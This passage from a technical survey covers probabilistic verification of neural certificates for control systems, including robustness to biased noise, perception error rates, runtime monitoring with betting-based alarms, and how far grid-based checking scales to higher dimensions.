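With r at the golden ratio, this is 1 + 1.236b. The certificate has no slack, so any bias towards rises breaks it. With r = 1.5 the factor is 0.972 + 1.056b, which is at most 1 as long as b is at most 1/38, or about 0.026. In exchange, the bound from x = 1 rises from 0.0081 to 0.0173. Smaller values of r tolerate more bias:

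| r | Largest tolerated bias | Bound from x = 1 | Bound from x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.618 | 0 | 0.0081 | 0.618 |
| 1.5 | 0.026 | 0.0173 | 0.667 |
| 1.4 | 0.050 | 0.0346 | 0.714 |
| 1.2 | 0.104 | 0.162 | 0.833 |

At a bias of 1/6, x no longer falls on average and no r above 1 works.

The golden-ratio bound is false for a biased coin. With b = 1/38, the exact probability of failure from x = 10 is 0.663, which is above the bound of 0.618 and just below 0.667. The bounds in the other rows hold even if the bias changes from step to step or depends on x, because the decrease condition applies to each state separately.

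A biased coin is a mild error because one step changes V by at most a fixed factor, so the error in X[V] is proportional to V. But a hidden fault that sends x straight to 11 multiplies V by a factor that grows as x falls. With r = 1.5, the certificate tolerates such a fault with probability up to 0.053 per step at x = 10, but only 0.00049 at x = 1. If the program kept running below 0, the tolerance would be about one in ten million at x = −20 and would keep shrinking as x fell.

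One can test whether the bias is small enough by flipping the coin. About 1,400 flips that split evenly give a 95% confidence interval of ½ ± 0.026. If the coin never changes, this confidence does not decline as the program runs, because whether the interval contains the true probability is settled before the first step.

### Error rates of perception networks

A controller with a camera acts on what a neural network detects. Nobody can write down the exact distribution of the network's errors, but one can measure error rates and allow for a range around each. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this for a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle.

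They divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and compute a confidence interval for the detection probability in each. For 95% confidence in the whole model with 20 bins, the union bound requires 99.75% confidence in each interval. But each interval covers only the average detection probability in its bin, and the probability varies within the bin because the detector works better at close range. They therefore fit a logistic curve to all the data and widen each interval, at both ends, by the amount the curve changes across the bin.

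In Cleaveland and colleagues' synthetic test, the detection probability is 0.62 at 30 metres and 0.38 at 40. The confidence interval for a bin that covers this range must be widened by 0.245 at each end, compared with about 0.025 for a one-metre bin in the middle. But narrow bins contain fewer data points, so their confidence intervals are wider before this adjustment. For a car that starts 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, the widened intervals gave a range that contained the simulated probability of safety at every bin width. Without the widening, the range contained it only for very small bins. The guarantee assumes that the true detection probability changes no more across a bin than the fitted curve allows, which they say was largely true in their case studies.

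The car stops or crashes within a limited number of steps, so this example avoids the problem of the horizon. For a run that never ends, the same intervals can go into a certificate's decrease condition. If the network detects the obstacle with probability p,

X[V](s) = p × (average of V after a detection) + (1 − p) × (average of V after a miss).

This is a straight line in p, so if it is at or below V(s) at both ends of an interval, it is at or below V(s) throughout. The verifier therefore checks two inequalities instead of one. At a state where V is at its lowest, V must not rise after either a detection or a miss. A useful certificate on a bounded state space therefore needs a place where the system stays safe whatever the network outputs, such as a parking space.

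The formula also assumes that the state determines the detection probability. But lighting affects detection too, and consecutive images share the same light, so one miss makes another more likely. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) studies Boeing's TaxiNet, a network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet estimates the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. An equal mixture gives 72.6%, which is too low for bright images and too high for dark ones.

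Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate model for each condition and combine them over a sequence of scenarios, each with a fixed duration. The probability of an error in two scenarios is the probability of an error in the first, plus the probability of no error in the first and an error in the second. They also give rules that cover any order of conditions, but the bound depends on the length of the sequence. A certificate whose expected value does not rise in either bright or dark conditions would cover any order and any length. It might be hard to find, because it would also have to cover permanent darkness. If darkness lasts only a limited time, adding a clock to the state removes that requirement.

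A system's error rates may also change when it moves to a new environment. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) use data from one environment to build a model with intervals for the error rates, and bound the system's probability of failure under that model by β. They then collect data in the new environment and combine them with a prior to compute the probability that the true error rates there lie within the old intervals. If that probability is 1 − γ, they have confidence 1 − γ that the system succeeds with probability at least 1 − β in the new environment. Wider intervals make γ smaller and β larger. The two numbers should stay separate because β bounds the risk of failure if the error rates lie within the intervals, while γ measures the doubt about whether they do.

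### One certificate for a family of models

An unknown quantity that stays fixed during a run can become part of the state. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) does this for Markov decision processes, which combine chosen actions with random steps. Each state becomes a pair (s, u), where u contains the unknown parameters. The ordinary rules then apply to a certificate V(s, u), which gives each value of u its own bound.

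For repulse, let p be the probability of a rise and let

V(x, p) = r(p)^(x−11),

where r(p) is the root above 1 of pr³ − r² + (1 − p) = 0. For a fair coin, r(p) is the golden ratio and the bound from x = 1 is 0.0081. For p = 10/19, which corresponds to b = 1/38, r(p) is 1.5 and the bound is 0.0173. A single function that covers both coins has to give the larger bound for both.

However, V(x, p) is valid only if the coin stays the same throughout the run. If a fair coin became biased partway through, V at x = 1 would jump from 0.0081 to 0.0173 without the program taking a step. A function that depends on p therefore suits a parameter that is unknown but constant. If the parameter can drift, either V must be independent of it and satisfy the decrease condition for every value it can take, or the state must include a model of the drift.

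Mallik and Žikelić's tool searches for polynomial certificates, along with a formula for the controller that may also depend on u. A controller that depends on u can only run if u is measured. They tested the tool on a one-dimensional random walk that starts between 2 and 3 and should reach 90 with probability at least 0.9. The tool divides the parameter range into boxes and tries to prove, for each box, either that some controller meets this requirement or that every controller misses the target with probability at least 0.1. In two of the three versions of the problem, it settled at least 87.5% of the range within three minutes. In the third, it settled 85% but did not reach 87.5% within the 15-minute limit.

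### Reusing a certificate after a local change

Sometimes a model is right except in one known place, such as a warehouse room where someone has spilled water. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) shows how much of a reach-avoid guarantee still holds when nothing is known about what happens there.

The original certificate C is a reach-avoid supermartingale that starts at 1 or less and guarantees success with probability at least ρ. Let m be the lowest value of C in the changed region. By Ville's inequality, C reaches m with probability at most 1/m, so the robot enters the region with probability at most 1/m. If we count every visit as a failure, the new guarantee is the smaller of

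ρ and 1 − 1/m.

The decrease condition still holds at every state outside the region, even next to it, because it concerns a single step from an unchanged state. If m is below 1, no guarantee remains. Lutz and colleagues also prove that the same certificate cannot give a better guarantee, since the region might trap the robot forever.

In their example, a robot moves between two rooms with a guaranteed probability of 0.88. When a third room, which is not on its way, becomes unpredictable, the guarantee falls to 0.70, so the lowest value of C in that room is about 3.3. On a longer journey, the original route passes through the changed room and loses its guarantee entirely, but an alternative route still has a guarantee of 0.88 × 0.84 × 0.75 × 0.62, or about 0.34.

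The calculation requires only a lower bound on the network over the changed region, which interval propagation provides. Training and checking a new certificate from scratch took 919 seconds on average, and VeRecycle was roughly a thousand times faster. On journeys through several rooms, its average guarantee was 0.38, compared with 0.20 for new certificates and 0.42 for retraining that started from the old ones. It did worst when the change was next to the final room, where the certificates on both possible routes had low values in places the robot didn't need to visit. The original conditions allow these low values.

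Ordinary safety certificates allow the same calculation. If repulse with a fair coin behaves unpredictably from x = 8 upwards, the probability of ever reaching that region from x = 1 is at most V(1)/V(8). With the golden-ratio certificate this is 0.034, compared with the original bound of 0.0081 on the probability of failure. The new bound holds without a time limit, but it requires knowing where the model is wrong.

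### Certificates checked only at samples

If a certificate is too large for a verifier to check, one can test it at random states. If the decrease condition holds at three million independent samples not used in training, then with 95% confidence, a new sample violates it with probability at most one in a million. This does not bound the probability of failure over an unbounded horizon, because a run can return to the violating states repeatedly.

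Let B be the set of states where the condition may fail, and suppose V rises there by at most c in expectation. Adding up the permitted rises, as for a c-martingale, gives

P(ever failing) ≤ V(s₀) + c × (expected number of visits to B).

If a run is in B with probability one in a million at each step, the expected number of visits to B over T steps is T/1,000,000, so the guarantee again depends on the time horizon. Even this assumes that the samples came from the states where runs spend their time.

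A claim with no time limit needs a separate argument that limits visits to B. A ranking supermartingale provides one if the task ends. If V is at least m throughout B, the probability of ever reaching B is at most V(s₀)/m, by the reasoning behind VeRecycle. The lower bound m must be proved over a set that contains B, and samples alone cannot prove it.

Other methods sample whole runs. In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025) train a network V without a model of the system, using runs of a fixed length T from randomly drawn starting states. For safety, V must be at most 0 on starting states and positive on unsafe ones. At each step of a run, V may rise by less than 1/T of the gap between its values on these two sets. With a gap of 1 and T = 1,000, V may rise by almost 0.001 per step.

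Their guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). With high confidence over the choice of training runs, the certificate's conditions fail on a new run from the same distribution with at most a small probability. The bound on that probability depends on how many training runs shaped the result. If a few of them alone would have produced the same network, the others serve as a test of it. The bound does not directly worsen as the number of state variables grows, whereas sampling individual states can require exponentially many samples. But the guarantee covers only T steps. Rickard and colleagues point out that the theory allows infinitely long runs, but no computer can store one and train on it.

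The equivalence in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* suggests a way to get a guarantee without a time limit from finite data. One first computes a region that the system cannot leave, by optimising a barrier function whose conditions must hold under every possible disturbance. Sampled runs then show that the system reaches this region safely within T steps with probability at least 1 − ε. The system stays safe once it is inside the region, so 1 − ε is also a lower bound on the probability of staying safe forever. The samples support only the claim about the first T steps. Safety after that depends on a hard limit on the disturbances, which no number of ordinary samples can confirm.

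### Monitoring a certificate in use

A monitor can test a certificate against the real system while it runs. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) does this for a neural barrier function by checking its conditions over a region around the current state. This avoids searching the whole state space, but guarantees safety only over a short prediction horizon.

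Random noise makes monitoring harder, because a one-step rise in V may be a violation or bad luck. In work from October 2026, Giacobbe and colleagues use a betting scheme to tell the two apart. The monitor keeps a running value called its wealth, which starts at 1. After each step, it subtracts the permitted change in V from the observed change and divides the result by a scale chosen in advance so that the resulting score, W, is never below −1. It then multiplies its wealth by 1 + λW, where λ is a stake between 0 and 1 that it chose before observing the step.

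If the certificate is valid, the expected score is at most 0 whatever happened before, so the wealth is a non-negative supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. A monitor that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, however long it runs. This guarantee doesn't depend on a model of the real system's probabilities.

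In one of their examples, a robot either moves 0.01 closer to its target at each step or slips back by the same distance. In the model, a slip has probability 1/4, so the distance falls by 0.005 per step on average, which is the permitted change. With their choice of scale, a slip scores 3/4 and a forward step scores −1/4. At a stake of 1/2, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. With the modelled probabilities, the average multiplier is exactly 1. If half the steps were slips, the wealth would typically reach 20 after about 32 steps.

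Small violations take far longer to detect. If the average score is at least ε, the time within which the paper can guarantee an alarm grows as 1/ε². When the full initial wealth is at stake, the bound for a 95% chance of detection is about 4,800 observations for ε = 0.1 and about 480,000 for ε = 0.01.

The choice of stakes also matters. A monitor that weights all past scores equally will miss a certificate's failure in one part of the state space if V still falls on average over the whole run. Giacobbe and colleagues also test a version that gives more weight to scores from nearby states. The table shows how many of the 50 runs had an alarm and, where at least half did, the median delay in observations.

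| Change to the system | Share of steps in violation | Equal weights | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, 8% heating loss | 25% | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, 12% heating loss | 38% | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.35 | 5.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, burst probability 0.45 | 11% | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Linear controller, 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 16 |
| Linear controller, 20% weaker | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (2,264) |

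They also changed the behaviour of systems with 16 pairs of neural controllers and certificates. A test of whether V rises in expectation raised an alarm in 43% of runs in the version with nearby states, compared with about 11% with equal weights.

A run without an alarm is therefore only weak evidence that a certificate is valid. With the controller 5% weaker, the decrease condition failed at every step, yet most runs raised no alarm. A monitor also gives no information about states that the run has not visited. The hardest error to detect is the one from the beginning of this section, a one-in-a-million chance of sudden failure that the model omits, because it leaves no trace in the observed states until the system fails. An alarm does not mean that the system is unsafe, either. A slightly biased coin invalidates the golden-ratio certificate for repulse but barely changes the probability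 of failure.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a similar monitor for systems that run in separate episodes. The certificate stays fixed within an episode, and between episodes the recorded runs can serve as counterexamples for further training. The limit on false alarms, α, applies to each episode, so with α = 0.05 and one episode a day, there could be a false alarm every 20 days on average. The shrinking schedule from the first section, with a limit of α/(k(k + 1)) for episode k, would keep the total at α. For a wealth-based monitor, the alarm threshold in episode 365 would then be about 2.7 million instead of 20. Since wealth grows exponentially during a steady violation, reaching the higher threshold would take about five times as long.

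## How far checking scales, and what is done to extend it

Researchers have checked neural certificates at every state only for small systems. Recent methods handle systems with up to about five state variables when the noise is random, and up to about eight when the disturbances are known only to stay within a fixed limit.

### Where the cost comes from

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 100 cells along each axis has 10⁴ cells in two dimensions, 10¹² in six and 10¹⁶ in eight. Checking them at a million cells per second takes 0.01 seconds in two dimensions, 12 days in six and 317 years in eight.

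Noise multiplies the number of network evaluations. If a system has two independent sources of noise and the verifier divides each into ten cells, every state cell needs 100 evaluations, and checking a six-dimensional system takes about three years. Continuous-time methods avoid these extra evaluations because they replace the average over the noise with derivatives of V.

A larger Lipschitz constant also requires a finer grid, as described earlier. Doubling it multiplies the number of cells by 256 in eight dimensions.

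The time needed to evaluate a network grows in proportion to its number of weights, but deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a linear condition is NP-hard. The problem is hard because such a network can encode a logical formula so that a violating input exists if and only if the formula has a solution. Every known exact algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Interval and linear bounds are fast to compute on any one box, but they tend to be looser for larger networks, so the verifier needs more boxes.

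### The largest certified systems

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) certifies continuous-time systems with random noise. Two other papers prove properties that hold on every run rather than with some probability. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) allows any disturbance up to a known limit, while *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) assumes there is no disturbance.

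| System | State variables | Certificate network | Noise | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric Brownian motion | 5 | Smooth network | Random | 32 hours |
| Tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | Smooth network | Random | 23 hours |
| Robot arm | 8 | One layer of 128 units | Limited disturbance | 9.5 hours |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | One layer of 128 units | Limited disturbance | 8.4 minutes |
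| Cart with a pole | 4 | Three layers of 128 units | Limited disturbance | 78 seconds |
| Control benchmark | 2 to 4 | Layers of 128, 256 and 128 units | None | 145 seconds |

The times for random noise include training, while those for limited disturbances cover only the check that V decreases, which takes nearly all of the verification time.

Some of these guarantees are narrow. The robot arm tolerates a vertical force of at most 0.025 newtons at its tip, about the weight of a 2.5-gram object. For the cart, the region the system provably never leaves covers about 5% of the states considered. The algorithm of Wei and colleagues can also report success when its lower bound is slightly negative, as long as its upper and lower bounds differ by at most 10⁻⁶. Near the arm's resting region, the decrease it has to prove is smaller than 10⁻⁶, so such a success would not rule out a small increase.

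In *SCORE*, Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026) compared several methods with a limit of ten minutes per task. Two methods that check neural Lyapunov functions with SMT solvers reached only 2 dimensions, and a third reached 10. Sum-of-squares programming, which uses convex optimisation to find polynomial certificates, reached 20. The paper's own statistical method reached 500, but it estimates the worst violation from samples rather than checking every state.

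The comparison is limited because it comes from a paper proposing a rival method and uses a linear system without noise. For any stable linear system, solving a set of linear equations gives a quadratic Lyapunov function, which takes seconds even in 500 dimensions. The results therefore show how general-purpose tools scale with the number of variables, but they don't show how large a system can be certified.

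### Certificates on a logarithmic scale

A strong guarantee can require a very steep certificate V. A proof that a system reaches its target safely with probability 0.999999 requires V to be at most 1 on starting states and at least 1,000,000 on unsafe ones. If these sets are a distance of 1 apart, the Lipschitz constant of V is at least 999,999. Scaling V down does not help, because its expected decrease shrinks by the same factor.

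*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by having the network represent the logarithm of the certificate. Let V = e^W, where W is the network's output. V is then positive whatever the weights are, and W only has to rise from 0 to ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. The decrease condition becomes

ln E[e^W(next state)] < W(s).

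A grid can still check this condition. Suppose W has Lipschitz constant L, and one step of the system multiplies the distance between two states by at most M. Take a state s within τ of a grid point g:

1. With the same noise, the values of W at the next states differ by at most LMτ.
2. The values of e^W there differ by at most a factor of e^(LMτ), and so do their averages.
3. The logarithms of those averages therefore differ by at most LMτ, while W(s) and W(g) differ by at most Lτ.

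It is enough for the left-hand side to be below W(g) by more than L(M + 1)τ at every grid point. This is the usual margin, but it uses W's small Lipschitz constant instead of V's very large one.

For example, let M = 1 and suppose V shrinks by 10% per step in expectation. Near the starting states, V is about 1 and falls by about 0.1, so a grid for V needs τ below 5 × 10⁻⁸. The logarithm of V falls by 0.105 everywhere, so τ can be 0.0038. Covering a distance of 1 then takes about 130 grid points instead of 10 million. The advantage of the logarithm is smaller if the verifier computes separate Lipschitz constants for different regions, since V is steep only near the unsafe set.

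Taking logarithms reduces the number of points along each axis, but the total still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 130 points per axis, six dimensions need about 5 × 10¹² points.

### Tighter bounds and graphics processors

A verifier needs fewer boxes if its bounds account for the slope of the function. Suppose every point of a box is within r of its centre. If the verifier uses only a Lipschitz constant K, the function may differ from its value at the centre by up to Kr. If the verifier also computes the slope at the centre and uses a limit H on the curvature, the remaining uncertainty is at most Hr²/2. With K = H = 1 and r = 0.01, this reduces the uncertainty from 0.01 to 0.00005.

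Wei and colleagues derive such limits for the second and third derivatives of networks that have a built-in Lipschitz constant. They also bound the number of boxes needed in the worst case. For finding the minimum of a function on a unit cube to within 0.001, with K = H = 1, the bound is about 10¹³ boxes in four dimensions and 10²⁷ in eight if the verifier uses K alone, and about 10⁷ and 10¹⁵ if it uses slope and curvature. Checking even 10¹⁵ boxes would be impractical, but in practice the algorithm needs far fewer than the worst case because it splits a box only when the bounds there are inconclusive.

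A graphics processor (GPU) can evaluate many boxes at once. For the quadrotor, it cut the check from 1.9 hours to 8.4 minutes, while the SMT solver dReal had not finished after six hours. The robot arm took more than 12 hours without a GPU. Halving the Lipschitz constant of its certificate cut the GPU time from 9.5 hours to 5.1. Wei and colleagues warn against lowering the constant much further, because a very flat network is hard to train and a fixed tolerance becomes coarse compared with the values being checked.

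With one layer of 128 units, the GPU took 13 seconds in four dimensions, 506 in six and about 34,000 in eight. If two more dimensions multiplied the time by 68 again, ten dimensions would take 27 days. The systems differ in other ways, so this is only a rough estimate.

Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. On each simplex they bound the network, its slope and the system's motion by linear functions. A linear function takes its lowest value on a simplex at a corner, so the verifier only needs to test the corners. If the bounds neither prove the condition nor reveal a counterexample, the verifier splits the simplex along its longest edge.

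On two problems with identical networks of two 64-unit layers, this took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, compared with 635 and 1,820 for dReal. The difficulty of the conditions can matter more than the size of the network. The network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units took 145 seconds and about 9,000 regions, while another problem, whose network had only two layers of 64 units, took 36 minutes and 3 million regions.

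Neither paper applies its method to systems with random noise. In continuous time, noise adds second derivatives of V to the decrease condition, and the curvature limits of Wei and colleagues could help bound these derivatives.

### Training until the proof succeeds

A network can pass every sampled test and still be hard to verify, because nothing in ordinary training rewards conditions that are easy to prove. Kong and colleagues put the proof into the loss function:

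1. They divide the state space into cells and compute an upper bound on how far the network could violate each condition anywhere in each cell.
2. The loss is a weighted sum of these bounds, which are themselves functions of the weights, so gradient descent can reduce them directly.
3. Every so often, the algorithm splits the cells with the largest possible violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions with room to spare.
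4. When the loss reaches zero, the conditions hold at every state, and no separate verification is needed.

They compared this with the method of Neustroev and colleagues, which trains on samples and verifies afterwards. The test system was geometric Brownian motion, whose noise is proportional to the state, and the aim was to prove that it reaches a target safely with probability at least 0.95.

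| State variables | Verifying afterwards | Training on bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92,911 cells, 54 seconds | 607 cells, 14 seconds |
| 3 | Out of memory at 434,186 cells | 7,319 cells, 11 minutes |
| 4 | Not attempted | 61,228 cells, 71 minutes |
| 5 | Not attempted | 342,208 cells, 32 hours |

Training on bounds can be slower. For a noisy pendulum, it used a fifth as many cells but took 423 seconds instead of 129. For Brownian motion, the time grew about twentyfold with each added variable, and at that rate six variables would take nearly four weeks. For ten variables, Kong and colleagues give only a statistical result that allows violations in a small part of the state space.

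The same loss can train a controller and its certificate together, which makes the controller easier to certify. For a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft with three state variables, this produced a controller that takes the aircraft safely from near-hover to forward flight with probability at least 0.95. The process took 23 hours and used 167,411 cells.

### Splitting a task or a system

A long task may be easier to certify in stages. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* represents a task as a graph whose nodes are regions of the state space. Each edge is a smaller task of getting from one region to another while avoiding unsafe states, with its own controller and reach-avoid supermartingale.

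If each certificate covers every state in which the preceding edge can end, the guaranteed probabilities multiply along a path, as in the robot's four-stage journey described earlier. A standard shortest-path algorithm can find the path with the highest product by treating −ln p as the length of an edge with probability p.

The computation needed for certification grows only in proportion to the number of edges, but each certificate still covers all the state variables. Composition also gives no useful guarantee without a time limit if a robot runs errands forever with the same guarantee below 1 for each, because the product of those guarantees shrinks towards 0.

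Splitting the system itself can reduce the number of variables that must be checked together. Zanotta and colleagues cite work on neural Lyapunov functions for networks of connected subsystems. With 100 cells per axis, checking twenty variables together takes 10⁴⁰ cells. If the variables form ten separate pairs, ten grids of 10⁴ cells are enough. In a real system the pairs influence one another, so each pair's certificate has to allow for the possible behaviour of the pairs connected to it. This works best when the links are weak and helps little when every variable strongly affects every other.

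### Programs with many cases

In verifiers for probabilistic programs, the number of cases can explode in a similar way. *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (Basgöze, Batz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that goes through an array of N numbers. For each positive entry, the program flips a fair coin, and on heads it sets a variable x to 0. The expected final value of x depends on which entries are positive, so a verifier that lists every case separately, as Caesar does, needs 2^N cases.

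But the expected value depends only on how many entries are positive. If k are positive, it is x/2^k. A decision diagram tests one entry at a time and merges branches that have the same remaining function. After i entries there are i + 1 possible counts, so the diagram has (N + 1)(N + 2)/2 nodes. For N = 20 that is 231 nodes, compared with more than a million cases.

The tool, DDSolve, carries out the weakest pre-expectation calculus directly on such diagrams. It also uses an SMT solver to remove branches whose conditions contradict each other. In a program that counts heads and tails up to 40, this reduced a diagram from 1,923,612 nodes to 1,723. This pruning is particularly important for k-induction, but in other calculations it often takes more time than it saves.

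DDSolve verified a network protocol with 25 participants and programs with hundreds of array entries, compared with 5 participants and about 5 entries for Caesar. Caesar was still faster on a few problems where pruning was slow or failed. Basgöze and colleagues cover only programs with discrete random choices. Decision diagrams would probably help less with neural invariants, because the linear pieces of a trained network mostly differ, which leaves few branches to merge.

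### The distance to learned world models

Neustroev and colleagues point out that networks for control are much smaller than networks for vision or language. The largest certificate network in the table of certified systems has about 66,500 weights and biases. Genie, a world model that Google DeepMind trained on videos of computer games in 2024, has 11 billion, about 165,000 times as many. To certify a system with such a model, a verifier would have to bound the expected value of V through both the world model and the certificate.

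The size of the state is an even greater obstacle. A 64-by-64-pixel colour image contains 12,288 numbers, so splitting each axis in two would give 2^12,288 cells. The methods from 2026 add a few dimensions at a time, and Wei and colleagues describe very high-dimensional systems as a fundamental open challenge.

Abstraction could avoid most of these dimensions if a few quantities determine the risk. For a car, a summary z might contain its speed and its distance to an obstacle but leave out the camera image. A certificate V(z) is valid for the full system if, from every full state with summary z, its expected next value is at most V(z). The car model of Cleaveland and colleagues does roughly this, replacing the image network with an interval for the detection rate. However, they estimated the interval from data, and proving that it holds for all images would again require analysing the network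 over the full set of images.

Mathematical arguments can also cover all states without a grid. In the simplest geometric Brownian motion, each variable xᵢ drifts towards 0 at rate axᵢ and has independent noise of strength σxᵢ. The expected rate of change of x₁² + … + xₙ² is (σ² − 2a) times that sum. If σ² is below 2a, the sum of squares is a certificate in any number of dimensions. By comparison, checking a five-dimensional system of this type with cells took 32 hours.

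AI systems could search for arguments like this, or for proofs that an abstraction is valid. They already write very long machine-checked proofs, such as the one about Signal's code. A proof assistant would check the result and reject any invalid argument.

This approach needs a system with structure that a proof can exploit, and a trained network may have very little. Proving that a ReLU network has no violating input is, in general, as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Most complexity theorists believe that the shortest proofs for some of these formulas grow faster than any fixed power of the formula's length. If they are right, some valid neural certificates have no proof of practical length, however capable the prover is.

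That limit applies to the worst case, and designers can try to avoid it by training networks to be easy to verify, as Kong and colleagues do. It is less clear that this would work for a world model, which has to reproduce the world's complexity. Even for small control networks, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a built-in Lipschitz constant restricts the functions a network can represent.
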